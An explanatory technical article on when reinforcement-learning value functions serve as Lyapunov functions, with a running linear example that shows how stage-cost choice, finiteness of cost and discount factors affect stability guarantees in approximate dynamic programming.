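# Value functions as Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning: stability guarantees from approximate dynamic programming and where they fail

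## What do a Lyapunov function and a value function measure?

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls at every step as a system moves, which proves that the system settles at a chosen target. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from the costs or rewards that follow its actions, a value function is the total future cost of running a given controller from a given starting point. A value function can also be a Lyapunov function. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which this holds for the best achievable value function: the system stays at the target once it is there, future costs are not discounted, and every state other than the target has a positive cost. Many methods that learn a controller and prove it stable rely on this overlap.

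### Systems that settle

A controlled system has a state x, the variables that describe it now, and an action u, the chosen input. In discrete time, the system moves in steps and a function f gives the next state, x' = f(x, u). In continuous time, f gives the rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u). A policy π is a rule that picks the action from the state, u = π(x); control engineers call it a "controller" or "feedback law". In reinforcement learning, the dynamics are usually random, so the state and action determine only the probabilities of the next state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) points out that control engineers more often write a deterministic function plus a disturbance. The classical definitions of stability are for the deterministic case.

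The system x' = 2x + u, where the state x and the action u are single numbers, is a simple example for trying out the definitions. With no action, the state doubles at every step, so any error grows without limit. The target is x = 0, and the cost of each step is x² + u², which penalizes distance from the target and effort.

A target has to be an equilibrium, a state that the system never leaves under its policy. It is stable if states that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, combine both requirements in one inequality, which says that the distance from the target after k steps is at most η(d, k). Here d is the starting distance, and η is a function that increases with d, is zero when d is zero, and shrinks to zero as k grows. In the example, the policy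 u = −1.5x halves the state at each step, so η(d, k) = d/2ᵏ satisfies the inequality. The policy u = −x leaves the state unchanged, so the target is stable but not asymptotically stable.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges. For u = −1.5x it is the whole line. Now suppose the motor is weak and u must lie between −1 and 1. From x = 1 the strongest correction gives x' = 2 − 1 = 1, and from any larger x the state grows under every policy. The region of attraction is therefore only the states strictly between −1 and 1.

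Errors often rule out exact convergence. If a faulty motor adds 0.1 to every step, the halving policy gives x' = 0.5x + 0.1, and the state settles at 0.2 instead of 0. Practical stability, or ultimate boundedness, is convergence to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the errors. Most guarantees for learned controllers are of this kind.

### Lyapunov's conditions

Checking convergence directly would mean following every trajectory forever. Lyapunov's method replaces this with a check on a single step, made at every state. It asks for a function L such that

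- L is zero at the target,
- L is positive everywhere else,
- L(x') < L(x) at every state except the target, where x' is the next state under the policy.

The last of these is the decrease condition. In continuous time, it requires a derivative, the gradient of L multiplied by f(x, π(x)), to be negative. Some authors, including Vernade and colleagues, also allow L to stay level. This weaker form gives stability but does not by itself guarantee convergence.

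The method works because the decrease condition keeps trajectories inside level sets of L. Suppose the condition holds at every state where L is at most some number c. From any of these states, the next value of L is also at most c, so the next state is in the same set, and so is every state after it.

The state also converges to the target if L and the dynamics are continuous and the level set is closed and bounded. The values of L keep falling and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit. Suppose the limit were a positive number m. The state would then stay in the part of the level set where L is at least m, and the drop in L per step has a smallest value there, which is greater than zero. Enough such drops would take L below m, which is a contradiction, so the limit is zero and the state approaches the target.

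Boundedness matters because if L flattens out far from the target, it can keep decreasing while the state goes to infinity. Proofs that cover every starting state therefore require L to grow without limit in all directions. When the decrease condition holds only near the target, a bounded level set on which it holds is proven to lie in the region of attraction, though it may be only a small part of it.

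The conditions don't fix the scale of L, so x², |x| and 100x⁴ all qualify for the halving policy. L therefore measures closeness to the target only loosely, and people often compare it to energy draining out of a system with friction. No general recipe produces an L for an arbitrary nonlinear system. Vernade and colleagues describe constructing one as hard work that takes skill and experience, and say that much of the adaptive-control literature of the past three decades has been devoted to it. Linear systems are easier because a quadratic function is enough and the decrease condition reduces to an inequality between matrices.

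### Value functions and the Bellman equation

A value function has a definite scale because it is a sum of costs. Let the stage cost r(x, u) be the cost of one step. The value function V of a policy at a state x is the sum of all stage costs from x onwards. In the example, u = −2x reaches the target in one step, with a total cost of x² + 4x² = 5x². The slower policy u = −1.5x has a cost of 3.25x² on its first step, and each later step's cost is a quarter of the previous one, so the total is about 4.33x². The policy u = −x has a cost of 2x² at every step forever, so its value is infinite. The optimal value function gives the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from each state.

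Reinforcement learning usually reverses the sign and maximises a sum of rewards. The algebra is the same, but rewards need not be related to distance from a target. In *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability*, Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie (2025) give an example where the reward is the distance from the origin, and the best policy drives the state to the farthest point it can reach.

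A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the cost k steps ahead by γ^k. Discounting keeps the sum finite when stage costs are bounded, and in economics it reflects that consumption now counts for more than consumption later. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can also make the optimal controller unstable.

The sum has a recursive form, the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy,

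V(x) = r(x, π(x)) + γV(x'),

so the cost from here is the cost of this step plus the discounted cost from the next state. For the optimal value function V*, the right-hand side carries a minimum over actions:

V*(x) = min over u of [ r(x, u) + γV*(f(x, u)) ].

In continuous time without discounting, the sum becomes an integral and the equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, min_u [r(x, u) + ∇V*(x) · f(x, u)] = 0. This partial differential equation can rarely be solved by hand.

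A solution of the Bellman equation is not always the optimal cost. Bertsekas (2015), in *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming*, takes a linear system of the same form as the running example but uses a stage cost of u², which penalizes only control effort. With x' = 2x + u, the equation then has two quadratic solutions, V = 0 and V = 3x². The optimal cost is zero, achieved by setting u = 0 at every step, but the state then doubles each time. The running example includes x² in its stage cost to rule this out.

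Depending on what the stage cost penalizes, a system can diverge at zero cost or converge at infinite total cost. Another of Bertsekas's examples shows the second case. The state moves from 1/m to 1/(m+1) at a cost of 1/m, so it converges to zero, but the costs shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite.

### Iteration, critics and actors

Value iteration, one of two standard ways to compute V*, starts from a guess, often zero everywhere, and repeatedly substitutes the current guess into the right-hand side of the optimal Bellman equation. On the running example without discounting, the first three rounds give x², 3x² and 4x². The minimising action in the second round is u = −x, which leaves the state unchanged. In the third round it is u = −1.5x, which halves the state. Stopping after two rounds therefore gives a policy that never drives the state to zero, but the policy from the third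 round makes the state converge to zero. For this reason, Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026), in *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, treat when to stop as a design problem.

Policy iteration starts from a policy instead. It computes that policy's value function, then switches at each state to the action that minimises the stage cost plus the discounted value of the next state, and repeats. Without discounting, the classical versions for linear systems must start from a policy that already stabilises the system. Otherwise the policy's value may be infinite, as it is for u = −x.

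Both methods need a value at every state, which a table or formula can supply only for small or linear problems. Approximate dynamic programming (ADP, sometimes called adaptive dynamic programming) replaces the exact V with a function that has adjustable weights. This function, called the critic, is either a neural network or a weighted sum of fixed features. The policy derived from it is called the actor and is often a second network. Training adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the Bellman residual, the amount by which the critic violates the Bellman equation at a state. In *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints*, Göhrt, Osinenko and Streif (2026) warn that in general no quantifiable relation holds between the true value function and its approximation. This is much of the reason stability is hard to prove in ADP.

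In *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, Werbos illustrates what a critic adds with the example of a fisherman who has a monthly quota. One month he falls short because the fish population has dipped. If he corrects the error at the next step by fishing harder, he meets the quota but leaves fewer fish for the month after, and repeating this eventually makes the population collapse. A common adaptive controller likewise adjusts itself to reduce the next step's error. Werbos's design keeps the same layout but replaces that error with the critic's estimate of all future cost.

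### Where the two ideas came from

Aleksandr Lyapunov published his method for differential equations in 1892. Richard Bellman's book *Dynamic Programming* appeared in 1957. Both ADP and reinforcement learning descend from its recursive treatment of cost, as Liu, Ha and Xue describe in *State of the Art of Adaptive Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*.

Werbos writes that in 1968 he proposed building a learning machine by approximating dynamic programming, and he dates his publications on training a critic to 1977–1981. Bernard Widrow independently published a working system in 1973 and introduced the word "critic". In 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson followed with a controller that had two adaptive elements, one of them a critic. By Werbos's account, this work merged into a single field around 1988–1990. He was a participant and his history is partly a claim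 to priority, but it shows that the link to stability was there early. Werbos states that the exact value function of a deterministic system is a Lyapunov function, and he presents critic training as a numerical way to find Lyapunov functions too complicated to derive by hand.

Pfrommer and colleagues trace the split between control theory and reinforcement learning to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which is in general too hard to solve. Control theorists turned to stability and robustness, which are often tractable to check with a Lyapunov function, and they choose costs so that the resulting value function is a Lyapunov function. Reinforcement learning researchers kept the goal of low cost or high reward and tackled the equation with iterative learning and neural networks. They choose rewards to encourage the behaviour they want, and the resulting value functions are often not Lyapunov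 functions. *Stability analysis of discrete-time finite-horizon discounted optimal control* similarly criticises work on discounted costs for concentrating mostly on optimality and largely ignoring stability.

### Stability and safety

Lyapunov's method returned to reinforcement learning mainly through safe reinforcement learning, according to *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025). It is useful there because a learning system has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of them will be bad. If a known policy has a large region of attraction, a bad trial is only a disturbance, since switching back to that policy returns the system to equilibrium as long as the state is still inside the region.

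A system that recovers can still do damage on the way. Take the policy u = −2.5x in the running example, so that x' = −0.5x, and suppose that a wall makes every state below −1 forbidden. From x = 4 the system goes to −2, then to 1, then to −0.5. It converges, and x² falls at every step, from 16 to 4 to 1 to 0.25, but the first step takes it through the wall.

Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on behaviour over time, distinguishes constraint satisfaction from convergence. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) separates requirements that must hold "always", such as staying out of an occupied room, from those that must hold "eventually", such as visiting a room at least once. Constraint satisfaction is an "always" requirement, whereas convergence concerns only where the system ends up, not the states it passes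 through on the way. Bertsekas formulates the "always" problem with a different stage cost, zero inside a permitted set and one outside it, and looks for the starting states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set forever.

A Lyapunov function can still help, because a trajectory that starts in one of its level sets stays there. If that level set contains no forbidden state, the trajectory never reaches one. For the policy that went through the wall, the largest such level set of x² runs from −1 to 1, and x = 4 is well outside it.

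## Why does an exact value function prove stability?

Without discounting, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy is V(x) = r(x, π(x)) + V(x'). Rearranging it gives

V(x') − V(x) = −r(x, π(x)).

So the value function V falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step. If the stage cost is positive at every state except the target, V satisfies the Lyapunov decrease condition. The other two conditions also hold. V is the current step's cost plus later costs that are never negative, so it is positive wherever the stage cost is. At the target, the system stays where it is at no cost, so V is zero there.

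This argument does not require the policy to be optimal. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) proves the result for any deterministic policy, on the set of states where the policy's value is finite. For the halving policy u = −1.5x, the value drops in one step from about 4.33x² to a quarter of that, a decrease equal to the stage cost of 3.25x².

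The proof needs two bounds. The stage cost must be at least some increasing function of the distance from the target, and the value function V must be at most another such function. Both functions are zero at zero distance and grow without limit.

Bounds like these can prove stability without solving for V. In the running example, the optimal value is at least x², because the cost of the first step alone is at least x². It is at most 5x², because u = −2x achieves 5x². Each step under the optimal policy lowers V by at least x², and therefore by at least 20%, so the state converges to zero at a geometric rate.

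### The running example, solved

The exact solution shrinks much faster than that. Try V = px² in the optimal Bellman equation:

px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + p(2x + u)² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2px/(1 + p), so the next state is x' = 2x/(1 + p). Substituting both back leaves p = 1 + 4p/(1 + p), or p² − 4p − 1 = 0. The roots are 2 + √5 and 2 − √5. A sum of nonnegative costs can't be negative, which leaves p = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236. Hence

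V = 4.236x², u = −1.618x, x' = 0.382x.

From x = 1, the first three steps are as follows.

| State | V before the step | Stage cost | V after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.236 | 3.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.528 | 0.090 |
| 0.146 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.013 |

With several state variables, p becomes a matrix P, the value function becomes xᵀPx, and the quadratic equation for p becomes the algebraic Riccati equation. Vernade and colleagues show that the drop in xᵀPx again equals the stage cost at every step. P also determines the controller's gain, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, so computing P gives the cost, the controller and the stability proof.

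### Continuous time

The continuous-time argument starts from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, min_u [r(x, u) + ∇V(x) · f(x, u)] = 0. Under the minimising action, the bracket itself is zero. The term ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory, so

dV/dt = −r(x, π(x)).

The value function V of any other policy with finite cost satisfies the same equation, with that policy's action in place of the minimization, provided V is differentiable.

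For dx/dt = 2x + u with cost x² + u², trying V = px² gives u = −px and again p² − 4p − 1 = 0. (This equation matches the discrete-time one only because the coefficient a in dx/dt = ax + u is 2, which makes a² equal to 2a.) The positive root is p = 4.236, so the policy is u = −4.236x and the state obeys dx/dt = −2.236x. The stage cost and the rate at which V falls are both 18.94x².

*Asymptotically-Stable Adaptive-Optimal Control Algorithm with Saturating Actuators and Relaxed Persistence of Excitation*, by Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha, applies this derivation to nonlinear systems whose actuators have limits. It replaces u² with a penalty whose slope grows without bound as the action nears its limit, so the resulting policy never exceeds the limit. The paper's theorem gives convergence from every starting state, but it assumes a smooth, positive solution that grows without bound in all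 directions. For dx/dt = 2x + u with u between −1 and 1, no such solution exists, because beyond x = 0.5 even the strongest action can't stop the state from growing.

Requiring smoothness is a real restriction because, as Bertsekas notes in his 2015 paper, the optimal cost can lack a derivative even in simple problems, such as bringing a second-order linear system to rest in minimum time. The discrete-time proof compares two values of V, so it needs no derivative.

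Showing that V is positive also takes more care in continuous time. In discrete time, the state spends a full step where it starts, so V is at least the first stage cost. In continuous time, the state may leave immediately. *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that very fast convergence can make an integral cost zero even though the stage cost is positive. One example is dx/dt = u with stage cost x² and no penalty on u. The policy u = −kx has total cost x²/(2k), which approaches zero as k grows. The optimal value is therefore zero everywhere and can't be used to prove stability. Adding a penalty on u fixes this example, since the optimal value for stage cost x² + u² is x².

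A stage cost with extra zeros causes a similar problem. *An Inverse Optimality Method to Solve a Class of Optimal Control Problems* (2010) finds that dV/dt is minus the stage cost for a system with three state variables, but uses V as a Lyapunov function only in a region where V is positive and |x₂| < π. The restriction is necessary because the stage cost is also zero at x₁ = −2π, x₂ = π, x₃ = 0.

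### What the stage cost has to penalize

If the running example's stage cost is u² alone, the proof fails. The optimal policy always applies u = 0 and incurs zero cost, so V = 0 everywhere. V then violates two Lyapunov conditions because it isn't positive away from the target and doesn't decrease along trajectories.

The Bellman equation's other solution, 3x², is a Lyapunov function, though for a policy that isn't optimal. Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, identifies it as the lowest cost that any stabilising linear policy can achieve. Under the policy that achieves it, u = −1.5x, 3x² falls to 0.75x², a decrease of 2.25x², which equals u².

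The starting point determines which of the two solutions an algorithm finds. Value iteration starting from zero stays at zero, but starting from x², it produces 2x², 2.67x² and 2.91x², and converges to 3x².

Bertsekas's remedy is to add a small penalty on the state. With stage cost 0.01x² + u², the optimal value is about 3.013x² and the optimal policy is about u = −1.502x. Any positive penalty, however small, changes the optimal policy from doing nothing to slightly more than halving the state. He proves more generally, for nonlinear systems, that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal cost approaches the best cost over stable policies, which can be higher than the optimal cost of the original problem.

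A system can converge even when the cost leaves out part of the state. Give the running example a second variable y with y' = 0.5y, which neither the action nor the cost involves. The optimal value is still 4.236x². This is zero whenever x is zero, whatever y is, so it isn't a Lyapunov function for the pair (x, y). The system converges anyway, because y decays to zero. With y' = 2y, the value function and the policy would be the same, but y would grow without limit.

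Detectability separates these cases. Bertsekas defines a linear system as detectable if the whole state tends to zero whenever the action and the penalized part of the state both do. An unpenalized variable may also be under control because it affects a penalized one, as velocity affects position.

When the system is detectable, a second function W can complete the proof. It has to satisfy

W(x') − W(x) ≤ r(x, u) − (a positive amount that depends on the distance from the target).

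At every step, V falls by r and W rises by less than r, so V + W falls. In the two-variable example, W = y² is enough, and V + W = 4.236x² + y² is positive everywhere except the target. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025) uses the fact that a quadratic W exists for every detectable linear system with quadratic costs.

Even a stage cost that is positive everywhere except at the target can fail to guarantee stability if it approaches zero far from the target. Suppose the stage cost is x²/(1 + x⁴) + u², the policy is always u = 0, and the state doubles at each step under that policy. Starting from x = 1, the costs are 0.5, 0.235, 0.062 and so on, with a total of about 0.82. The value is finite and falls at every step, even though the state goes to infinity.

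Bertsekas's 2015 paper rules this out by requiring that, for every positive distance from the target, the stage cost stays above some positive number at all states farther away. If the total cost is finite, the state can then spend only finitely many steps beyond that distance. Since this holds for every distance, however small, the state converges to the target.

### Where the value is finite

If the value is infinite, the Bellman equation reduces to ∞ = r + ∞, and subtracting V(x') from both sides is undefined. Under u = −x, the value is infinite from every starting state except zero. For this reason, So and Fan caution that the set where a policy's value is finite may be tiny or even empty, so their theorem does not by itself produce a stable controller.

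A state has a finite optimal value if at least one policy can bring it to the target at finite cost, so the stability proof for the optimal policy covers every state covered by the proof for any other policy. For the weak motor, with u between −1 and 1, the optimal value is finite exactly on the states strictly between −1 and 1. These states make up the whole region of attraction, whereas an arbitrary Lyapunov function may cover only part of it.

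Bertsekas reads the optimal cost V* as a Lyapunov function in just this sense. Adding up the Bellman equation over k steps gives

V*(x₀) = (the first k stage costs) + V*(x_k).

If the left side is finite, so is V*(x_k), and the trajectory stays in the set of states where V* is finite. V*(x_k) is the tail of a convergent sum, so it tends to zero as k grows. These conclusions require only nonnegative costs. To show that the state also tends to the target, we need either a stage cost that grows with distance from the target or a detectability condition.

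A system can converge even when its value is infinite, so an infinite value is not in general evidence of instability. His system moves from 1/m to 1/(m+1) at a cost of 1/m, so it converges to 0 although the total cost is infinite. The value is infinite only because of how the cost was chosen. If each step cost 1/m² instead, the total from 1 would be about 1.64 and the proof would apply.

For linear policies with quadratic costs, a finite total cost is equivalent to stability, given detectability. With u = −kx in the running example, each stage cost is (2 − k)² times the previous one, so the sum is finite exactly when |2 − k| < 1, which is also the condition for stability. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves the corresponding equivalence for discounted costs, with a weaker notion of stability, and notes that it can fail without an assumption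 of this kind on the cost.

The sum must also continue after the state first reaches the goal. So and Fan illustrate this with a point mass that must reach position 1, at any speed, with acceleration limited to between −1 and 1. A policy that minimises the time of first arrival is still moving when it reaches the goal, so it overshoots and ends up in a repeating orbit. A policy that minimises a cost applied at every step away from the goal, with no end time, arrives later and stays there.

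### Small values near the target

Asymptotic stability requires trajectories to converge to the target and to stay close to it if they start close. The proof uses the upper bound on V to establish the second requirement. In the running example, consider a policy that sends every nonzero state between −1 and 1 to 1, and every state at or beyond 1 in absolute value to 0. Every trajectory reaches the target within two steps, the value is finite everywhere, and V falls by the stage cost, which is never less than x². But a state of 0.01 first jumps to 1, so the target is not stable. This failure appears as a discontinuity in V, which is zero at the target but about 5.96 at x = 0.01.

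For the optimal value function, it is enough that some policy reaches the target from nearby states at low cost. Bertsekas treats this as a kind of controllability condition. In the running example, the policy u = −2x meets it because its cost from state x is only 5x².

All of these conclusions hold for the system in the Bellman equation, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the real motor can only apply actions between −1 and 1. At x = 1.2, the policy u = −1.618x gives −1.94, but the motor applies −1, so the state moves to 1.4 and V rises from 6.1 to 8.3. An error in the coefficient of x can be harmless. If the true system is x' = 2.5x + u, the state is multiplied by 0.882 at each step and still shrinks, but if it is x' = 3x + u, the state is multiplied by 1.382 and grows. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* notes that delays and neglected dynamics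 can also invalidate the prediction.

### From a Lyapunov function back to a cost

Conversely, if L is a continuous Lyapunov function for a policy that drives the state to the target, then L is also that policy's value function when the stage cost is the drop in L at each step, L(x) − L(x'). When these costs are added up along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is L at the starting state. For the halving policy, x² is the value function for the cost 0.75x².

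That is true almost by definition, and it doesn't make the policy optimal. Inverse optimality is the stronger result that every control Lyapunov function is the optimal value function for some meaningful cost. A control Lyapunov function is defined without first choosing a policy. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and at every other state some action decreases it. *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues, 2024) takes "meaningful" to mean a state cost that is positive away from the target plus a positive penalty on effort.

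In the running example, x² is a control Lyapunov function, and it is the optimal value function for many costs:

- with stage cost x²/2 + u²/7, the optimal policy is u = −1.75x;
- with stage cost x²/3 + u²/5, the optimal policy is u = −1.667x.

Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche (2021) describe the general case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: each such function is optimal for a continuum of stage costs, which have different optimal policies.

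This list does not include every stabilising policy. A cost of the form qx² + ρu² makes the halving policy optimal with value function x² only if q = 0 and ρ = 1/3, which is the effort-only cost again. No cost of this form with q ≥ 0 makes a slower policy optimal. Halving is also optimal for the stage cost x²/2 + (x + u)², which mixes state and action. The best policy is then u = −1.5x, and its value is x².

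Tesfazgi and colleagues give an explicit construction in continuous time for systems in which the action enters linearly. It starts from a control Lyapunov function L and a desired stage cost. The controller pushes the state in the direction that lowers L, with a strength λ(x) chosen so that λ∇L satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation in place of ∇V. At each state this equation is quadratic in λ, so λ can be found without solving a partial differential equation. For dx/dt = 2x + u with cost x² + u², starting from L = x² gives λ = 4.236 and u = −4.236x, the optimal policy found earlier.

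The construction recovers the true optimum here because L and the optimal value function have level sets of the same shape, as symmetric functions of one variable always do. With more variables, the shapes usually differ. The controller then still stabilises the system and minimises a meaningful cost, but that cost is a modified version of the one the designer started with.

Tesfazgi and colleagues use inverse optimality to learn from human demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the cost that a demonstrator is minimising, which normally requires solving an optimal control problem for every candidate cost. Tesfazgi and colleagues search over control Lyapunov functions instead, so every candidate comes with a stabilising policy. This restriction loses no generality if the demonstrator brings the system to a single target, because a stable system always has a Lyapunov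 function.

Control engineers use the same idea to design controllers. *Speed-Gradient Inverse Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, by Ornelas-Tellez, Sanchez and colleagues, starts with a discrete-time control Lyapunov function and obtains a stabilising controller that minimises a meaningful cost. A version for systems with disturbances treats the disturbance as an opponent. According to *Generating a robustly stabilizable class of nonlinear systems for a converse optimality* (2021), each robust control Lyapunov function solves the equation of a meaningful game between the controller and the disturbance.

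## What does a discount factor do to the proof?

The drop in V equals the stage cost only when γ = 1. With a smaller discount factor, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy is V(x) = r(x, π(x)) + γV(x'). Solving it for V(x') and subtracting V(x) gives

V(x') − V(x) = [ (1 − γ)V(x) − r(x, π(x)) ] / γ.

So V falls in a step exactly when

r(x, π(x)) > (1 − γ)V(x).

With discounting, a positive stage cost no longer guarantees that V decreases. V is the sum of the current and later stage costs, weighted by 1, γ, γ² and so on. Multiplying these weights by 1 − γ makes them sum to 1, so (1 − γ)V is a weighted average of those costs. V falls if the current stage cost is above this average, and rises if it is below the average because larger costs are still to come.

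The discounted quantity γᵏV(x_k) falls at every step, but the shrinking γᵏ can cause this even while the state grows. Granzotto (2019) notes in *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees* that if V is finite, γᵏ times the k-th stage cost must go to zero, but the stage cost itself may diverge.

### An optimal policy that diverges

For a linear system x' = Ax + Bu with stage cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the optimal value function is still a quadratic, xᵀPx. De Brusse and colleagues give the discounted Riccati equation for P:

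P = Q + γAᵀPA − γ²AᵀPB(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

The running example has A = 2 and B = Q = R = 1, which reduces this to γp² + (1 − 5γ)p − 1 = 0. The optimal policy is u = −2γpx/(1 + γp), and the next state is x' = 2x/(1 + γp). The state shrinks only if γp > 1. Putting γp = 1 into the quadratic gives p = 3 and γ = 1/3, so the optimal policy stabilises the system only for γ above 1/3.

| γ | V | Policy | Next state | Stage cost | (1 − γ)V |
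|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.236x² | −1.618x | 0.382x | 3.618x² | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4x² | −1.5x | 0.5x | 3.25x² | x² |
| 0.5 | 3.562x² | −1.281x | 0.719x | 2.640x² | 1.781x² |
| 1/3 | 3x² | −x | x | 2x² | 2x² |
| 0.2 | 2.236x² | −0.618x | 1.382x | 1.382x² | 1.789x² |

At γ = 0.2, the optimal policy makes the state grow by 38% per step. From x = 1 the state goes to 1.382 and then 1.910, while V rises from 2.24 to 4.27 and then 8.16. The stage costs also rise, but the discounted stage costs shrink (1.382, 0.528, 0.202, ...) and sum to 2.236. The policy that is optimal without discounting, u = −1.618x, would stabilise the system, but its discounted cost from x = 1 is higher, at 3.727. A better optimiser would therefore not stabilise the system, because the diverging policy has the lower discounted cost.

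Gaitsgory and colleagues explain this with a change of variables. Multiplying the state and action at step k by γ^(k/2) turns the discounted problem into an undiscounted one for the system x' = √γ(Ax + Bu). The discounted value function is a Lyapunov function for that system under the same policy, but from the same state, the real system's next state is larger by a factor of 1/√γ. At γ = 0.2 that factor is 2.236, so the real state grows even though the scaled state shrinks to 0.618 of its size at each step.

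Finite discounted cost is therefore a weaker property than stability, as *discounted infinite horizon lqr* (2017) also points out. In the running example, even u = 0 has a finite cost at γ = 0.2, since the total is x² + 0.8x² + 0.64x² + … = 5x².

### Why not set γ close to 1?

Discounting makes value functions easier to compute. Granzotto shows that if no stage cost exceeds M, value iteration started from zero has an error of at most γⁿM/(1 − γ) after n rounds. After 20 rounds, this bound is about 0.000002M at γ = 0.5 but 82M at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 0.99 it takes 917 rounds to fall below 0.01M. *Policy iteration* (2022) describes the same conflict for policy iteration, whose near-optimality bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1, even though stability needs γ close to 1.

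These are worst-case bounds, and the conflict can be much milder in practice. In the running example, undiscounted value iteration starts from zero and reaches 4.2x² in four rounds, while the true value is 4.236x².

A small γ also removes the need for a stabilising policy at the start. According to de Brusse and colleagues, a common technique is to begin with a small γ and raise it in stages. In the running example:

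- at γ = 0.2, the policy u = 0 has value 5x², and one round of policy iteration improves it to u = −x;
- at γ = 0.5, u = −x has value 4x², and another round gives u = −1.333x, which stabilises the system;
- from there, ordinary policy iteration can continue with γ = 1.

Raising γ from 0.2 straight to 1 after the first round would fail, because u = −x has infinite undiscounted cost.

### How much can a test prove?

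For a known linear system with policy u = Kx, the quickest way to check stability is to compute the eigenvalues of A + BK and confirm that all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value. De Brusse and colleagues want tests based on the value function because a learning algorithm approximates V anyway and could use it to certify the policy.

The decrease inequality r > (1 − γ)V is one such test. A simpler test drops the cost of effort from r and requires Q + (γ − 1)P to be positive definite, which means that xᵀQx exceeds (1 − γ)V at every state except the target. In the running example, this condition is 1 > (1 − γ)p, which holds only for γ above 0.75. As the table shows, at γ = 0.75 the simpler test counts the x² of stage cost that comes from the state but omits the 2.25x² that comes from effort.

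Gaitsgory and colleagues derive a version of the simpler test for nonlinear systems. It requires that, at every state, V is at most C times the lowest possible stage cost, with C below 1/(1 − γ). An upper bound on V is enough to check this, and the cost of any known policy is such a bound, so the optimal policy doesn't have to be known. In the running example, the policy u = −2x has cost 5x², which gives C = 5 and proves stability for γ above 0.8.

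The running example itself comes from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* restates their test for linear systems, which adds a quadratic term to V and looks for suitable matrices by solving linear matrix inequalities, a kind of constraint that convex optimisation handles well. The test uses the undiscounted solution p = 4.236, so a single calculation covers a whole range of discount factors. Here the added quadratic term doesn't help, and the bound works out as p/(1 + p), or 0.809. (Certificates that require a decrease only over several steps can lower it.)

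| Test on the running example | What it uses | Proves stability for |
|---|---|---|
| Stage cost exceeds (1 − γ)V | discounted V and the policy | γ > 1/3 |
| State cost alone exceeds (1 − γ)V | discounted V | γ > 0.75 |
| Bound from u = −2x | the cost of one known policy | γ > 0.8 |
| Linear matrix inequalities | undiscounted V | γ > 0.809 |

The first test is exact here only because the state is a single number, so V falls exactly when the state gets closer to zero. With two variables, a stable system can move temporarily to a state of higher value. Gaitsgory and colleagues give the example x₁' = 2x₁ + u₁, x₂' = x₁ + 2x₂ + u₂, with stage cost x₁² + x₂² + u₁² + u₂². The optimal policy stabilises this system for γ above about 0.311, but V is a Lyapunov function only for γ above about 0.334. Between these values, V rises at some states although every trajectory converges. The simpler test is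 satisfied only for γ above 0.846.

### When a larger γ destabilises the system

The gap can also be very large. De Brusse and colleagues study a system with

A = [−0.97, 0; 3.88, 0.97], B = [2; −1], Q = diag(2, 3), R = 5,

where semicolons separate the rows. The optimal policy stabilises it for γ below 0.02, fails from 0.02 to 0.12, and stabilises it again above 0.12. The test r > (1 − γ)V succeeds only from γ = 0.97 upwards.

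At very small γ, the system is stable because it converges without any action (the eigenvalues of A are −0.97 and 0.97) and the optimal policy does almost nothing. A slightly larger γ makes the controller act, but mainly to reduce the cost of the next step, and this pushes an eigenvalue past 1. A theorem guarantees stability for every γ sufficiently close to 1, but increasing γ can also destabilize a system, as raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 does here.

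The new test in the same paper requires

γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q + (γ − 1)P

to be positive definite. It succeeds from γ = 0.30 upwards on this system, and above 1/3 on the running example. The proof looks only at eigenvectors, the directions in which the controlled system just multiplies the state by a number. Suppose one of these numbers is at least 1 in absolute value. V then doesn't fall along that direction. But the optimal action satisfies u = −γR⁻¹BᵀPx', so a large next state implies a large effort, and the effort costs at least the first term of the test. If the test holds, the stage cost is then greater than (1 − γ)V and V has to fall, which is a contradiction. V may still rise at other states, and this is why the new test can succeed where V itself is not a Lyapunov function.

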